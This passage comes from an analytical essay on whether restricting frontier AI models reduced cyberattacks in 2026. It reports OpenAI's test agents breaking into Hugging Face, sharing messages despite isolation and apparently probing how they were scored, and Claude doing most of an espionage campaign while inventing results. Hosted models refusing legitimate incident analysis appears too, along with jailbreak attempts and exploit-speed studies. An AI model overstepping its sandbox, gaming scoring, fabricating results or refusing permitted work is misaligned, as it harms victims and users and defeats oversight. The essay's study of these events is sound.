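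Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had evidently found them while Anthropic's reports were waiting, and an attacker could do the same.

A month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Fasano and colleagues still described the defenders' head start in terms of the 10,000 flaws found. The number of vulnerable systems patched by 28 August would be a better measure, in line with Commey's formula for a defender window.

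By the same standard, Z.ai's own two-week delay was very short. Even if its security partners had found a serious flaw on the first day, an average fix would have used up the whole period and left no time to install it.

### Firefox and other quick repairs

Well-prepared organisations can use early access to find and fix vulnerabilities, as Mozilla did. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's report that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

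Firefox downloads its updates automatically, so most users probably had these fixes long before August. Mozilla also had paid engineers and existing systems for testing code, removing duplicate reports and checking patches. A volunteer who maintains a small library has few of these advantages.

Mozilla argues that making flaws easy to find will eventually favour defenders. An attacker needs only one unknown flaw and can spend months looking for it, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, but that advantage shrinks if defenders can find the same flaws with little effort. This is plausible for a browser whose maker can fix hundreds of flaws in one release, but much less so for software that nobody has time to maintain.

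Other large companies also sped up. In June 2026, notable organisations added about 1,550 high- and critical-severity entries to the public catalogue of software flaws, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview (Epoch AI, 2026). A fix usually exists by the time a flaw is published, but the count doesn't show how many customers installed it.

Defenders didn't always need the restricted model. Anthropic says that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. This suggests that authority to change the code can matter as much as the strength of the model, but it doesn't show that the weaker model was just as useful, because these flaws may have been easier than the ones Mythos Preview found.

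Some benefits don't appear in any count of fixes. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Partners also use it to check new code before release, which prevents flaws that someone would otherwise have to report and repair later.

### How a fix can help an attacker

When a vendor publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions, and the difference points to the flaw. Every system without the fix is still vulnerable. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its installation. In open-source projects, the gap can begin before users have anything to install, because the corrected code often appears in public days or weeks before the release that contains it.

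Turning a fix into an exploit used to take scarce experts a long time. In 2017, the malicious program WannaCry spread around the world 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit after disclosure.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much Anthropic's models shorten that work. (An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some users haven't yet patched.) For each of 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, they gave the models the public code change, the severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but no internet access. An exploit counted only if it could read a secret file that the engine should have protected, and if it worked on the old version but not the new one.

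Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of the 18 flaws. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Users, by comparison, had waited a median of 19 days between the public code change and the release. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each.

The team then tried 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Its source code is secret, so Mythos Preview had to work from the compiled program, but it still produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each exploit cost about $2,000, and no other model produced any. With Microsoft's automatic update service, a fix typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices.

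Neither test was a complete attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, so an attacker would still have to defeat the browser's other protections. The Windows exploits only work for someone who already has access to the machine. The researchers also switched off the public models' safeguards, which a criminal would have to get past. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits if people believe Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell.

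Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, later got a more worrying result with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything more than loading the page. It succeeded against all six versions, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

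Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would also face some of that cost, but could then reuse, share or sell the set-up. The six successes are not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional flaw, which was not yet public. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

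GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, even though the team spent about another $100,000 on the attempt. The team warns that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, interrupted the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could do the same just as easily.

The speed of exploitation matters because users install fixes gradually. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the fix each week. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, about 5% of the machines are still exposed when it is ready, compared with about 82% if they need two days.

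Fixes protect users better if they install them before attackers have a capable model. After 28 August, anyone who can run GLM-5.3 could use a published fix to work out the flaw and exploit it before users install the fix. Maintainers can't avoid this risk by leaving flaws unfixed, because the same model can also help attackers find those flaws.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, releasing them faster, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping fixes private is difficult for open-source projects that do all their work in public. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but if a fix becomes public just after an update, an attacker who needs two days to develop an attack from it still has about five days to use it before the next update. Hospitals and factories are exposed for much longer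 because they often run machines that staff can update only during planned maintenance.

### Gold Eagle and the shortage of people

The US government has set up a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, called Gold Eagle, to try to relieve the bottleneck. It was already operating when the government announced it in July 2026. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, and the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security support it. Software companies, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source providers can take part. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, from the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle's job as coordinating the discovery, validation, disclosure and repair of flaws.

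If several companies scan the same library with similar models, a clearinghouse could merge their reports before they reach the maintainer. It could also tell maintainers which flaws to fix first. Cybersecurity Dive adds that a clearinghouse could help operators protect industrial systems that they can't patch, and publicise fixes that users have written for software that no longer gets updates.

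GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share their findings. They have reason to hesitate, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Gold Eagle also can't write every patch itself. Unless it brings more engineers or money to the projects that need them, it may only organise the list of flaws that overworked maintainers have to fix.

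Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. It is supporting Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers sort through reports, and says it will gradually shift Glasswing's support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

### When safeguards block the defender

Restraint can also hinder defenders. AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. When its responders asked hosted models to help analyse the attack data, the models refused, so the responders ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers instead.

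The refusals are understandable because records of an attack are full of the attacker's commands and code, so a request to explain them can look like a request to repeat them. Self-hosting avoided the refusals and kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights less than a month before the break-in, so an open release helped a victim almost immediately. But this doesn't justify publishing every capability, because GLM-5.2 scored zero on Anthropic's internal exploit benchmark, which suggests that a model can help investigate an attack without being able to build the most dangerous exploits. The case for releasing GLM-5.2 is therefore stronger than for releasing GLM-5.3.

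The same openness helps intruders. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, so it would help a burglar and an investigator equally.

A developer could instead give defenders trusted access, or emergency access during an incident. Anthropic already had a programme in May that removed some safeguards for vetted security professionals. Trusted access would solve much of the problem for organisations that enrol in advance. An organisation that hasn't enrolled needs an answer within hours, and the developer has to check that the person asking is the victim and not the attacker. The victim may also be unwilling to send evidence to an outside company.

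Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If Hugging Face had relied on emergency access from OpenAI, it would have unknowingly sent its evidence to the company probably responsible for the attack.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

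Refusals and vetting restrict customers, so they did not protect Hugging Face from less restricted agents inside OpenAI. The earlier ledger also omits this harm, because it counts attacks by people who misuse a model, and nobody had told these agents to break into Hugging Face. A developer that withholds a dangerous model still has to contain the copies it tests, and any partner that runs a version with fewer safeguards has to contain that version too.

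## Have attackers switched, and have attacks grown?

In the few real attacks where investigators could name the AI model, it was usually a closed one. Hackers discuss open-weight models and occasionally use them, but there is no clear public case yet of a group moving to one after a ban or a refusal. Attacks probably grew in the autumn of 2026. Criminals tried to exploit newly published flaws on a very large scale, and Canada, Britain and the European Commission all reported AI-assisted breaches. Nobody knows how much of this activity involved open-weight models, because someone who runs a model on a private machine leaves no record with a provider.

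### Which models turn up in real attacks

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations in September 2025, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. In November, Anthropic described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* and said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored it. Claude's safeguards didn't stop the operators. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made only a handful of important decisions in each operation. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also made up some results, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated it for ten days, closed the accounts and warned the targets.

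Of all attackers, a capable state should depend least on a restrained model. Chinese developers had already published good open-weight models by then, yet these operators chose an American service whose owner could watch them. The most likely reason is quality, since AISI estimated that open-weight models were then six to ten months behind closed ones. The same group might choose differently now that the lag is shorter. The case doesn't show how readily a blocked attacker switches, because Claude's safeguards never really blocked this one, and Anthropic didn't report what the group used after the ban.

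OpenAI said in October 2025 that the hackers it had banned were mostly adding AI to methods they already used, and that some worked with several companies' models. A hacker who has accounts with two or three providers loses little when one closes their account.

The clearest early case of attackers using an open-weight model comes from Ukraine. In July 2025 its computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a malicious program called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence. The program used a Qwen model from China's Alibaba to write commands while it ran on a victim's computer. However, it reached the model through a service hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut off its access. There is also no sign that a closed model had refused the group first.

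Criminals took more interest in open-weight models after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Another researcher thought criminals could use it to build tools, such as malicious chatbots, that they had previously bought from each other.

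Forum talk is weak evidence of actual use. Baker added that many of the AI-made exploits used in real attacks weren't very good, and that few criminals had the skill to expand their operations much by using AI. He said this two months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so both claims may be out of date.

Some criminals keep trying after a model refuses. Rapid7, another security company, recovered the files of a group that steals cryptocurrency through fake support calls and counterfeit apps. The files included an attempt to get past an unnamed language model's safety controls. The group evidently spent some effort trying to get around a refusal, but we can't tell from the attempt whether it then gave up, succeeded or found another model.

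### Stolen access to closed models

The largest recent campaign in which the AI models used have been identified ran partly on other people's accounts. On 30 November 2026, *React2Keys*, by the security company CloudSEK, described an attacker who had compromised systems at more than 400 organisations. CloudSEK had gained access to some of the attacker's infrastructure. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, names SoftBank and Harvard University among the victims. In ten days from 9 November, the attacker took more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other secrets from about 19,000 servers.

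AI tools helped an attacker find targets, check which stolen credentials worked and rank them by value, according to TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. Nearly 3,000 of the credentials were for AI services. The attacker used hijacked accounts for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to extend the campaign, so earlier victims paid for the AI used against later ones.

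In the ledger, stolen accounts raise k, the share of attackers who reach a closed model despite the restraint. They also weaken a main attraction of open weights, their low price, because a criminal with a stolen subscription pays nothing. The criminal still faces the provider's safeguards and monitoring, though a stolen trusted-access account would have fewer restrictions.

The evidence of AI use is better here than for almost any other attack that autumn, because it comes from the attacker's own files, including a log of 1.9 million lines. CloudSEK identified six AI tools, each with its own role. Two weeks earlier, a second team, OpenSourceMalware, had also found heavy AI use in what Cimpanu thinks was the same campaign.

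A model's name in a log doesn't prove that the model helped with the hacking. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* reports that an attacker sent requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to check which stolen keys still worked and what they allowed. Those requests would look much the same however capable the model was.

It is harder to tell how much the AI added. The attacker got in through React2Shell, a flaw in common web software that has had a fix since December 2025. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* describes an earlier campaign that used the same flaw to steal the same kinds of credentials from at least 766 servers. Cybersecurity Dive notes that everything in that campaign was automatic once the hackers had identified a target, and Talos attributes this to a purpose-built collection tool, not to AI. The November attacker reached about 25 times as many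 servers, but that ratio doesn't measure the effect of AI, because Talos gives only a minimum and the two attackers may have differed in effort and money as well as tools.

### Why the record favours closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own logs for misuse and publish some of what they find, but nobody can do this for a private copy of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. Investigators learn that an attacker used a private copy only if they get hold of the attacker's computer, make an arrest or find clues in the malicious code. Lists of known cases will therefore overstate the share of attacks that use closed models.

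The bias can be large. Let C be the true number of attacks that use closed models and O the number that use privately run open-weight models. Let v and w be the shares of each that investigators identify. The apparent share of open-weight attacks is then

**w × O / (v × C + w × O)**

Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators identify half of the attacks that use closed models but only one in twenty of those that use private copies of open-weight models. If attackers use each kind equally often, open-weight models will appear in 9% of known cases. Even if they account for 80% of attacks, they will appear in only 29% of known cases. The small number of documented cases involving open-weight models is therefore compatible with a good deal of displacement, but isn't evidence for it.

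Cases that investigators reconstruct from an attacker's own files are less biased, because the files can reveal any model the attacker used. The hacker whose files OALABS recovered had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and React2Keys also relied on closed models. Two cases are too few to generalise from. Both attackers also left a lot of evidence behind, and attackers careful enough to run their own model may be less likely to expose their servers.

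Malicious code can contain hints that a model wrote it. TechNadu's *AI-Generated Malware Exploits React2Shell Vulnerability as LLM-Assisted Cyberattacks Target Cloud Infrastructure* describes a program that had infected 91 machines and that the security company Darktrace caught in a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attacks. Darktrace concluded that a language model had written the program, because it contained notes about educational use and its code didn't disguise what it did, whereas human-written malware usually does. These are reasonable clues, but they don't identify the model, and a more careful attacker's code wouldn't contain them.

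### What happened in "Black October"

The name refers mainly to one week of disclosures. Hacktron's *October’s Critical CVEs, Two Weeks On* lists five that became public between 16 and 23 October 2026:

- PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites;
- a flaw in Brotli, compression software from Google that many other programs contain;
- four flaws in Plex Media Server, which people mostly run at home;
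- a flaw with the highest possible severity score in GitLab, where programmers store and test code;
- eight weak keys at eMudhra, a company that issues the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites.

Defenders used AI to find the most serious of these, PHP2Shell. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the AI company Calif discovered it with OpenAI's frontier models, and Google's security company Wiz discovered it with in-house models. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible but had never got one to work. PHP2Shell is therefore good evidence that strong models had made old software easier to search for flaws, but it isn't evidence that criminals had found the flaws with an open-weight model.

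Attackers quickly exploited the discovery. Volunteers did much of the work on the fix, and details leaked before it was ready. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its honeypots on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure, and couldn't explain how the attacker knew about the flaw. Cloudflare's chief executive said attempts rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it.

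Far fewer attacks succeeded. An exploit for PHP2Shell that works on one server rarely works on another without changes, and Wiz hadn't seen a complete successful attack in its own data. In the best-documented campaign, attackers took control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. According to Hacktron, Dream Research, which found the campaign, saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

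Hacktron also tested how well models could adapt the exploit to a new target. Closed frontier models did it in hours, but none of the open models it tried succeeded. So in Hacktron's tests, c in the ledger was close to zero for this task. If the firewall attackers used a model to adapt their exploit, it was more likely a closed one. Hacktron expects the gap between closed and open models to shrink.

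The other disclosures caused less reported harm. The makers of Plex had released a fix in early August, but many users hadn't installed it when a researcher published a description of the flaw on 16 October. About a day later, criminals began attacking and installing software that mines cryptocurrency at the victims' expense. When the company ELLIO replayed an attack on Brotli in its laboratory, the last step failed in all 50 attempts. Nobody had publicly reported an attack on the new GitLab flaw, though attackers were exploiting an older one. Browsers blocked eMudhra's weak keys before any confirmed misuse.

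### The breaches of October to December

Several governments then reported being attacked. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) covers breaches in Canada, in Britain and at the European Commission. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* gives the scale of the Canadian breach. Zvi Mowshowitz covers the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in *AI #193*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, and Cimpanu lists several breaches from late November.

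| Incident | Reported damage | Published evidence that attackers used AI | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell firewall attacks, October | 24 firewalls taken over | Signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server | Unknown |
| European Commission, detected 22 October | Several applications shut down, most back by 19 November | The Commission's statement | Not named |
| Binance, late October | More than $5.6 billion stolen | None | None |
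| React2Keys, November | More than 50,000 secrets from over 400 organisations | The attacker's own files | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and others |
| UK welfare and pensions department, late November | Some services offline | The prime minister's statement | Not named |
| Canadian export-permit system, found 25 November | 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents affected | Government statement that AI use was apparent | Not named |
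| Flemish waste-collection platform, November | Personal data of more than 1.2 million users stolen | None | None |
| Banks in Ghana, November | At least six banks attacked, transaction limits halved | None | None |

The governments may well have good evidence, but they haven't published it. Canada said only that the activity appeared to involve AI-enabled tools, and it didn't link the breach to the British or European attacks. It also said many of the underlying techniques and flaws were well known, and that AI let attackers find and use them faster. If so, attackers may not have needed a model as strong as Mythos Preview, and several closed or open-weight models could have been enough. CERT-EU, which oversees cybersecurity for EU institutions, warned about "publicly available AI tools", which could mean either downloadable weights or an ordinary chatbot subscription.

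A breached organisation has some reason to stress how advanced its attackers were, since it makes the breach look less avoidable. That is a reason to want technical evidence from the three governments, though not to dismiss what they say.

Even a confirmed AI attack may not come from a criminal. BetaKit reports that the research organisation Transluce warned Canada in early October about an apparent attempt by an AI system to break into Library and Archives Canada. Because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, investigators have to consider that such an attempt may have come from a developer's own test.

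The evidence that attacks grew overall is broad but vague. ČT24's *Kanada zaznamenala kybernetický útok na své sítě s využitím AI* carries a Reuters report that security companies in North America, Europe and elsewhere reported more breaches, but it gives no count. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that people who respond to cyberattacks were overstretched. Both reports are consistent with a real increase in attacks, but the October flaws would have kept responders busy even if attacks had stayed level.

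Any total of the damage would also depend heavily on whether it included the Binance loss, which was large enough to make a possibly ordinary autumn look like a historic rise in harm. There is no public evidence that AI played a part in that loss.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is the best-known defender of the view that critics exaggerated the danger from open weights. By April 2026 he had conceded, in his post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that the case for worrying about cyberattacks was more nuanced than earlier warnings about open models, which had concerned more hypothetical harms.

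In early autumn, before the October disclosures, he went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was little evidence that much had changed. He expected a leak to cause a clear increase in incidents, but thought it would speed up an existing trend rather than cause a sudden jump in risk. He also said his opponents had made a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cripple computer systems on an unprecedented scale.

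On 30 October he partly reconsidered. He still largely stood by the argument, but he was nervous about it and noted that he isn't a security expert. He admitted that he should have defined "fine", and that the word understated the trouble ahead for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described the coming instability reasonably. He still believed the software industry would adapt, at considerable expense.

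Lambert also argued that one exploit isn't a finished attack. To repeat what GLM-5.3 did to Firefox in Epoch AI's test, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the malicious page. This is true, but it's a small obstacle for the many criminals who already send deceptive links. The expense and the failure against Chrome are better reasons to doubt that the test result would lead directly to mass theft.

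Lambert quotes some of these warnings. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread. Mowshowitz predicted that attackers would have unknown flaws in nearly all software, and that chaos would follow. Anthropic's statement is too vague for a few months of evidence to refute. Lambert partly accepts this, saying he is judging both the content of the warnings and how people heard them.

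By early December the strict version of the prediction hadn't come true. Governments had taken services offline for days, and hackers had stolen enormous sums and a great deal of data, but nobody had reported lasting damage to essential systems across a country. Even if someone had, it would be difficult to attribute the damage to open-weight models, because the model used is unknown in almost every case.

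### Replies to Lambert's argument

Mowshowitz answers the optimistic view in *AI #192*, though he doesn't address Lambert there. Writing before the Binance theft, he accepts that there had been no major damage so far, but attributes this to well-intentioned security researchers having carried out most of the important break-ins. He thinks the world is on "borrowed time" until criminals do the same. On this view, October showed what criminals will be able to do, and low damage now is weak evidence about damage next year.

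Saxe expects criminals who run open-weight models privately to find unknown flaws without anyone noticing, develop reliable exploits, and run long romance and investment scams with very little human supervision. He concludes that the debate should move beyond keeping frontier models from attackers. Saxe therefore agrees with Lambert that withholding Mythos mattered less than people thought, but his reason is that attackers will have the capability anyway, whereas Lambert thinks it does limited harm. Uren similarly reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, a group of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that access limits could no longer restrict these abilities to well-meaning users.

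The boldest claim about what caused the recent surge in attacks comes from an interview in Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business magazine. The interviewer says that people attribute the surge to capable open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. The expert agrees that modified open-weight models have become powerful weapons for states and criminal groups, but objects to singling out China. The claim may prove right, but neither of them offers data in the free part of the interview, and the attackers in React2Keys, the campaign with the best evidence, used closed models.

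Lambert's comparison has a problem that these replies don't mention. An open release in April would have come before the defenders' head start, and GLM-5.3 came after it. If little happened after GLM-5.3, the capability may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have worked. How much the delay explains depends on how much defenders fixed in that time. They fixed a lot in Firefox but very little in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned.

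Lambert's distinction between a faster trend and a sudden jump is also compatible with restraint having been worthwhile. If a public model of this strength added an illustrative 10 units of harm a month, releasing it in April instead of late August would have added about 47 units over the 143 days. Someone could reasonably call that world "more or less fine" and still prefer to avoid the extra harm.

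### Other explanations for the autumn

**More people were looking for flaws.** Mythos Preview's partners, OpenAI's programme for open-source software and companies such as Wiz were all searching widely used code, so disclosures would have risen even if no criminal had used an AI model. But disclosures can lead to attacks, as Plex and PHP2Shell show, so some of the growth in attacks may be a side effect of defenders' work with closed models. Restraint at one company wouldn't have prevented that, though better coordination of disclosures might have.

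**Closed models had improved too.** GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out in September. An attacker with a stolen or poorly monitored account may have had more help in October than in July without downloading an open-weight model. This counts against the claim that open weights caused the surge. It doesn't help the case for restraint either, since it would mean that the safeguards on closed models were failing to stop a lot of misuse.

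**The timing of open-weight releases doesn't closely match the October wave.** In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz notes that no major Chinese open-weight model came out between 21 September and 16 October. DeepSeek published an updated model on 17 October, but the disclosures had already begun. A new release therefore can't have set off the wave, though attackers may have needed those weeks to put GLM-5.3 to use.

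**Better detection also raises the count.** If there are 100 breaches a month and organisations go from noticing 30 of them to noticing 45, attacks appear to have risen by 50%. Organisations checked their systems more thoroughly after PHP2Shell, and officials who have recently read warnings about AI are more likely to look for signs of it. The share of breaches described as AI-assisted could therefore rise faster than the share that actually are AI-assisted.

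**Too little time had passed to test the prediction.** The first October disclosure came 49 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A gang that began building a harness on the release date and took eight weeks would have finished on 23 October, after Lambert first declared the prediction wrong. Victims may then need weeks or months to notice a break-in.

A single quarter is also too noisy to show whether attacks have changed. If a country normally has about 20 serious breaches a quarter, and they occur independently, chance alone could easily produce anything from 11 to 29. A rise from 20 to 28 would therefore be weak evidence of a change, even if it felt like a crisis to the people responding. Lambert concluded too much from a quiet September, and a terrible October would likewise be weak evidence that open-weight models were to blame.

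### What data would separate displacement from growth?

Counting attacks by type of model isn't enough to show whether attackers have switched. Suppose closed developers tighten their safeguards, and monthly attacks with closed models fall from 100 to 60 while attacks with open-weight models rise from 20 to 50. The total falls from 120 to 110, whoever is behind the 30 extra open-weight attacks. If they come from people who lost access to a closed model, three-quarters of the blocked misuse has moved. If they come from newcomers who would have used open-weight models even without the new safeguards, none of it has moved.

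To tell these apart, investigators would have to follow the same attackers over time. When a provider bans a group, it could give an outside body details of the group's servers, malicious code and other identifying traces, some of which providers already publish. The outside body would check whether the group reappears and which model, if any, it uses. An outside body would be preferable because providers have a commercial interest in the result. The share of banned groups that reappear with an open-weight model would be an estimate of s, and comparing these groups' success before and after the ban would help to estimate c.

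Security companies could also keep a shared register of every attacker's server they recover. For each server, they would record which models the attacker used, whether those models ran privately or through a host, whether the account was stolen, and whether a model had refused the attacker first. The register would still miss careful attackers, but it wouldn't depend on the providers' logs.

Measuring growth requires counting all attacks, including those that don't use AI. Otherwise, a gang that starts using AI for its usual attacks would be counted as a new threat. Insurance claims, ransom payments and days of lost service are better measures than disclosures or attempted attacks, provided their definitions stay fixed. Analysts would need to report the number of incidents as well as the total loss, because a few enormous thefts could distort the total.

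A comparison between kinds of flaw could then test whether open weights contributed. Researchers would sort flaws into those that GLM-5.3 can exploit and those that only closed models can, as Hacktron's PHP2Shell test begins to do, and compare attacks on each group before and after 28 August:

**effect = (change for flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit) − (change for the others)**

If monthly attacks on the GLM-5.3 group rose from 40 to 70 and attacks on the other group rose from 40 to 55, the estimated effect of the release would be the difference between the two increases, or 15 attacks a month. The other group's increase would represent whatever affected both groups, such as better detection or stronger closed models. This assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the release. That is doubtful, because flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit are probably easier for people and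 older models to exploit too. Researchers would therefore have to check that attacks on the two groups had moved together in the months before the release.

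## Is biology a different case?

AI developers also restrict help with biological weapons, and open-weight models can weaken those restrictions too. GLM-5.2, for example, answers sensitive biology questions more readily than American closed models. But a would-be bioterrorist still has to do the laboratory work. In the largest public trial of AI help with such work, beginners with AI models were no more likely to finish than beginners with only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025, and both closed and open-weight models have improved since.

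### How capable are open-weight models in biology?

AISI says its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag applies to hacking and can't be carried over to other fields. The most thorough public comparison in biology dates from August 2025, when OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first trained a private copy as a malicious user might, so that it would stop refusing and be as good as possible at biology. The assumed attacker had expert staff and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

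The altered copy refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. OpenAI compared it with a version of o3, its closed model from April 2025, that also didn't refuse. The copy beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the copy did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528.

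SecureBio's results suggest a lag of about four months behind o3. An ordinary criminal would have faced a longer lag, because OpenAI used its own best training methods to get that score. o3 was also no longer OpenAI's most worrying model. The company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July, as "High" in biology, meaning it might meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered gpt-oss fell short of that level, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

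OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss added little marginal risk, because on most of the biology tests some existing open-weight model already scored about as well. But Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, so they acknowledge that they underestimated what those models could do at worst. This strengthens the case for release, since gpt-oss probably added even less risk than the scores suggest. It also means that total risk was higher than it seemed, because the models already available were more dangerous than they looked.

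There is less evidence on newer models. Zhang, whose project at Tsinghua dealt with how developers describe attackers, notes that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, but CAISI didn't test whether it also matched it in dangerous biology. The closest test CAISI reported was GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 90.9% and GPT-5.5 95.5%. GLM-5.2 seems to know about as much science as recent closed models, but all three scores are near the maximum, and the questions don't test laboratory work.

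CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology questions. It complied much more often than the American models and gave more detail, though it complied less often than the other Chinese models tested. The American models had their public safeguards switched on, including any classifiers, while GLM-5.2 ran as it would on a private machine, so this is a fair comparison of what a malicious user could get from each. However, CAISI scored only compliance and level of detail, so some of the answers may have been wrong.

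Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that in July 2026 the security company Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to discuss biological weapons despite their safeguards. This test also left open whether the information would work. The British and American governments' joint assessment of Kimi K3 that month concerned hacking, as did the main published assessments of GLM-5.3. The published evidence therefore covers open-weight models' refusals in biology better than the usefulness of their answers.

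### Does a model help a beginner in the laboratory?

Refusing to help someone make a virus reduces risk only if the help would have made a difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help made a difference for 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without a teacher or written instructions.

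The five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants first had to measure liquids accurately. They then had to complete the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus, and finally measure genetic material. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so the trial tested the kind of help that restraint is meant to prevent.

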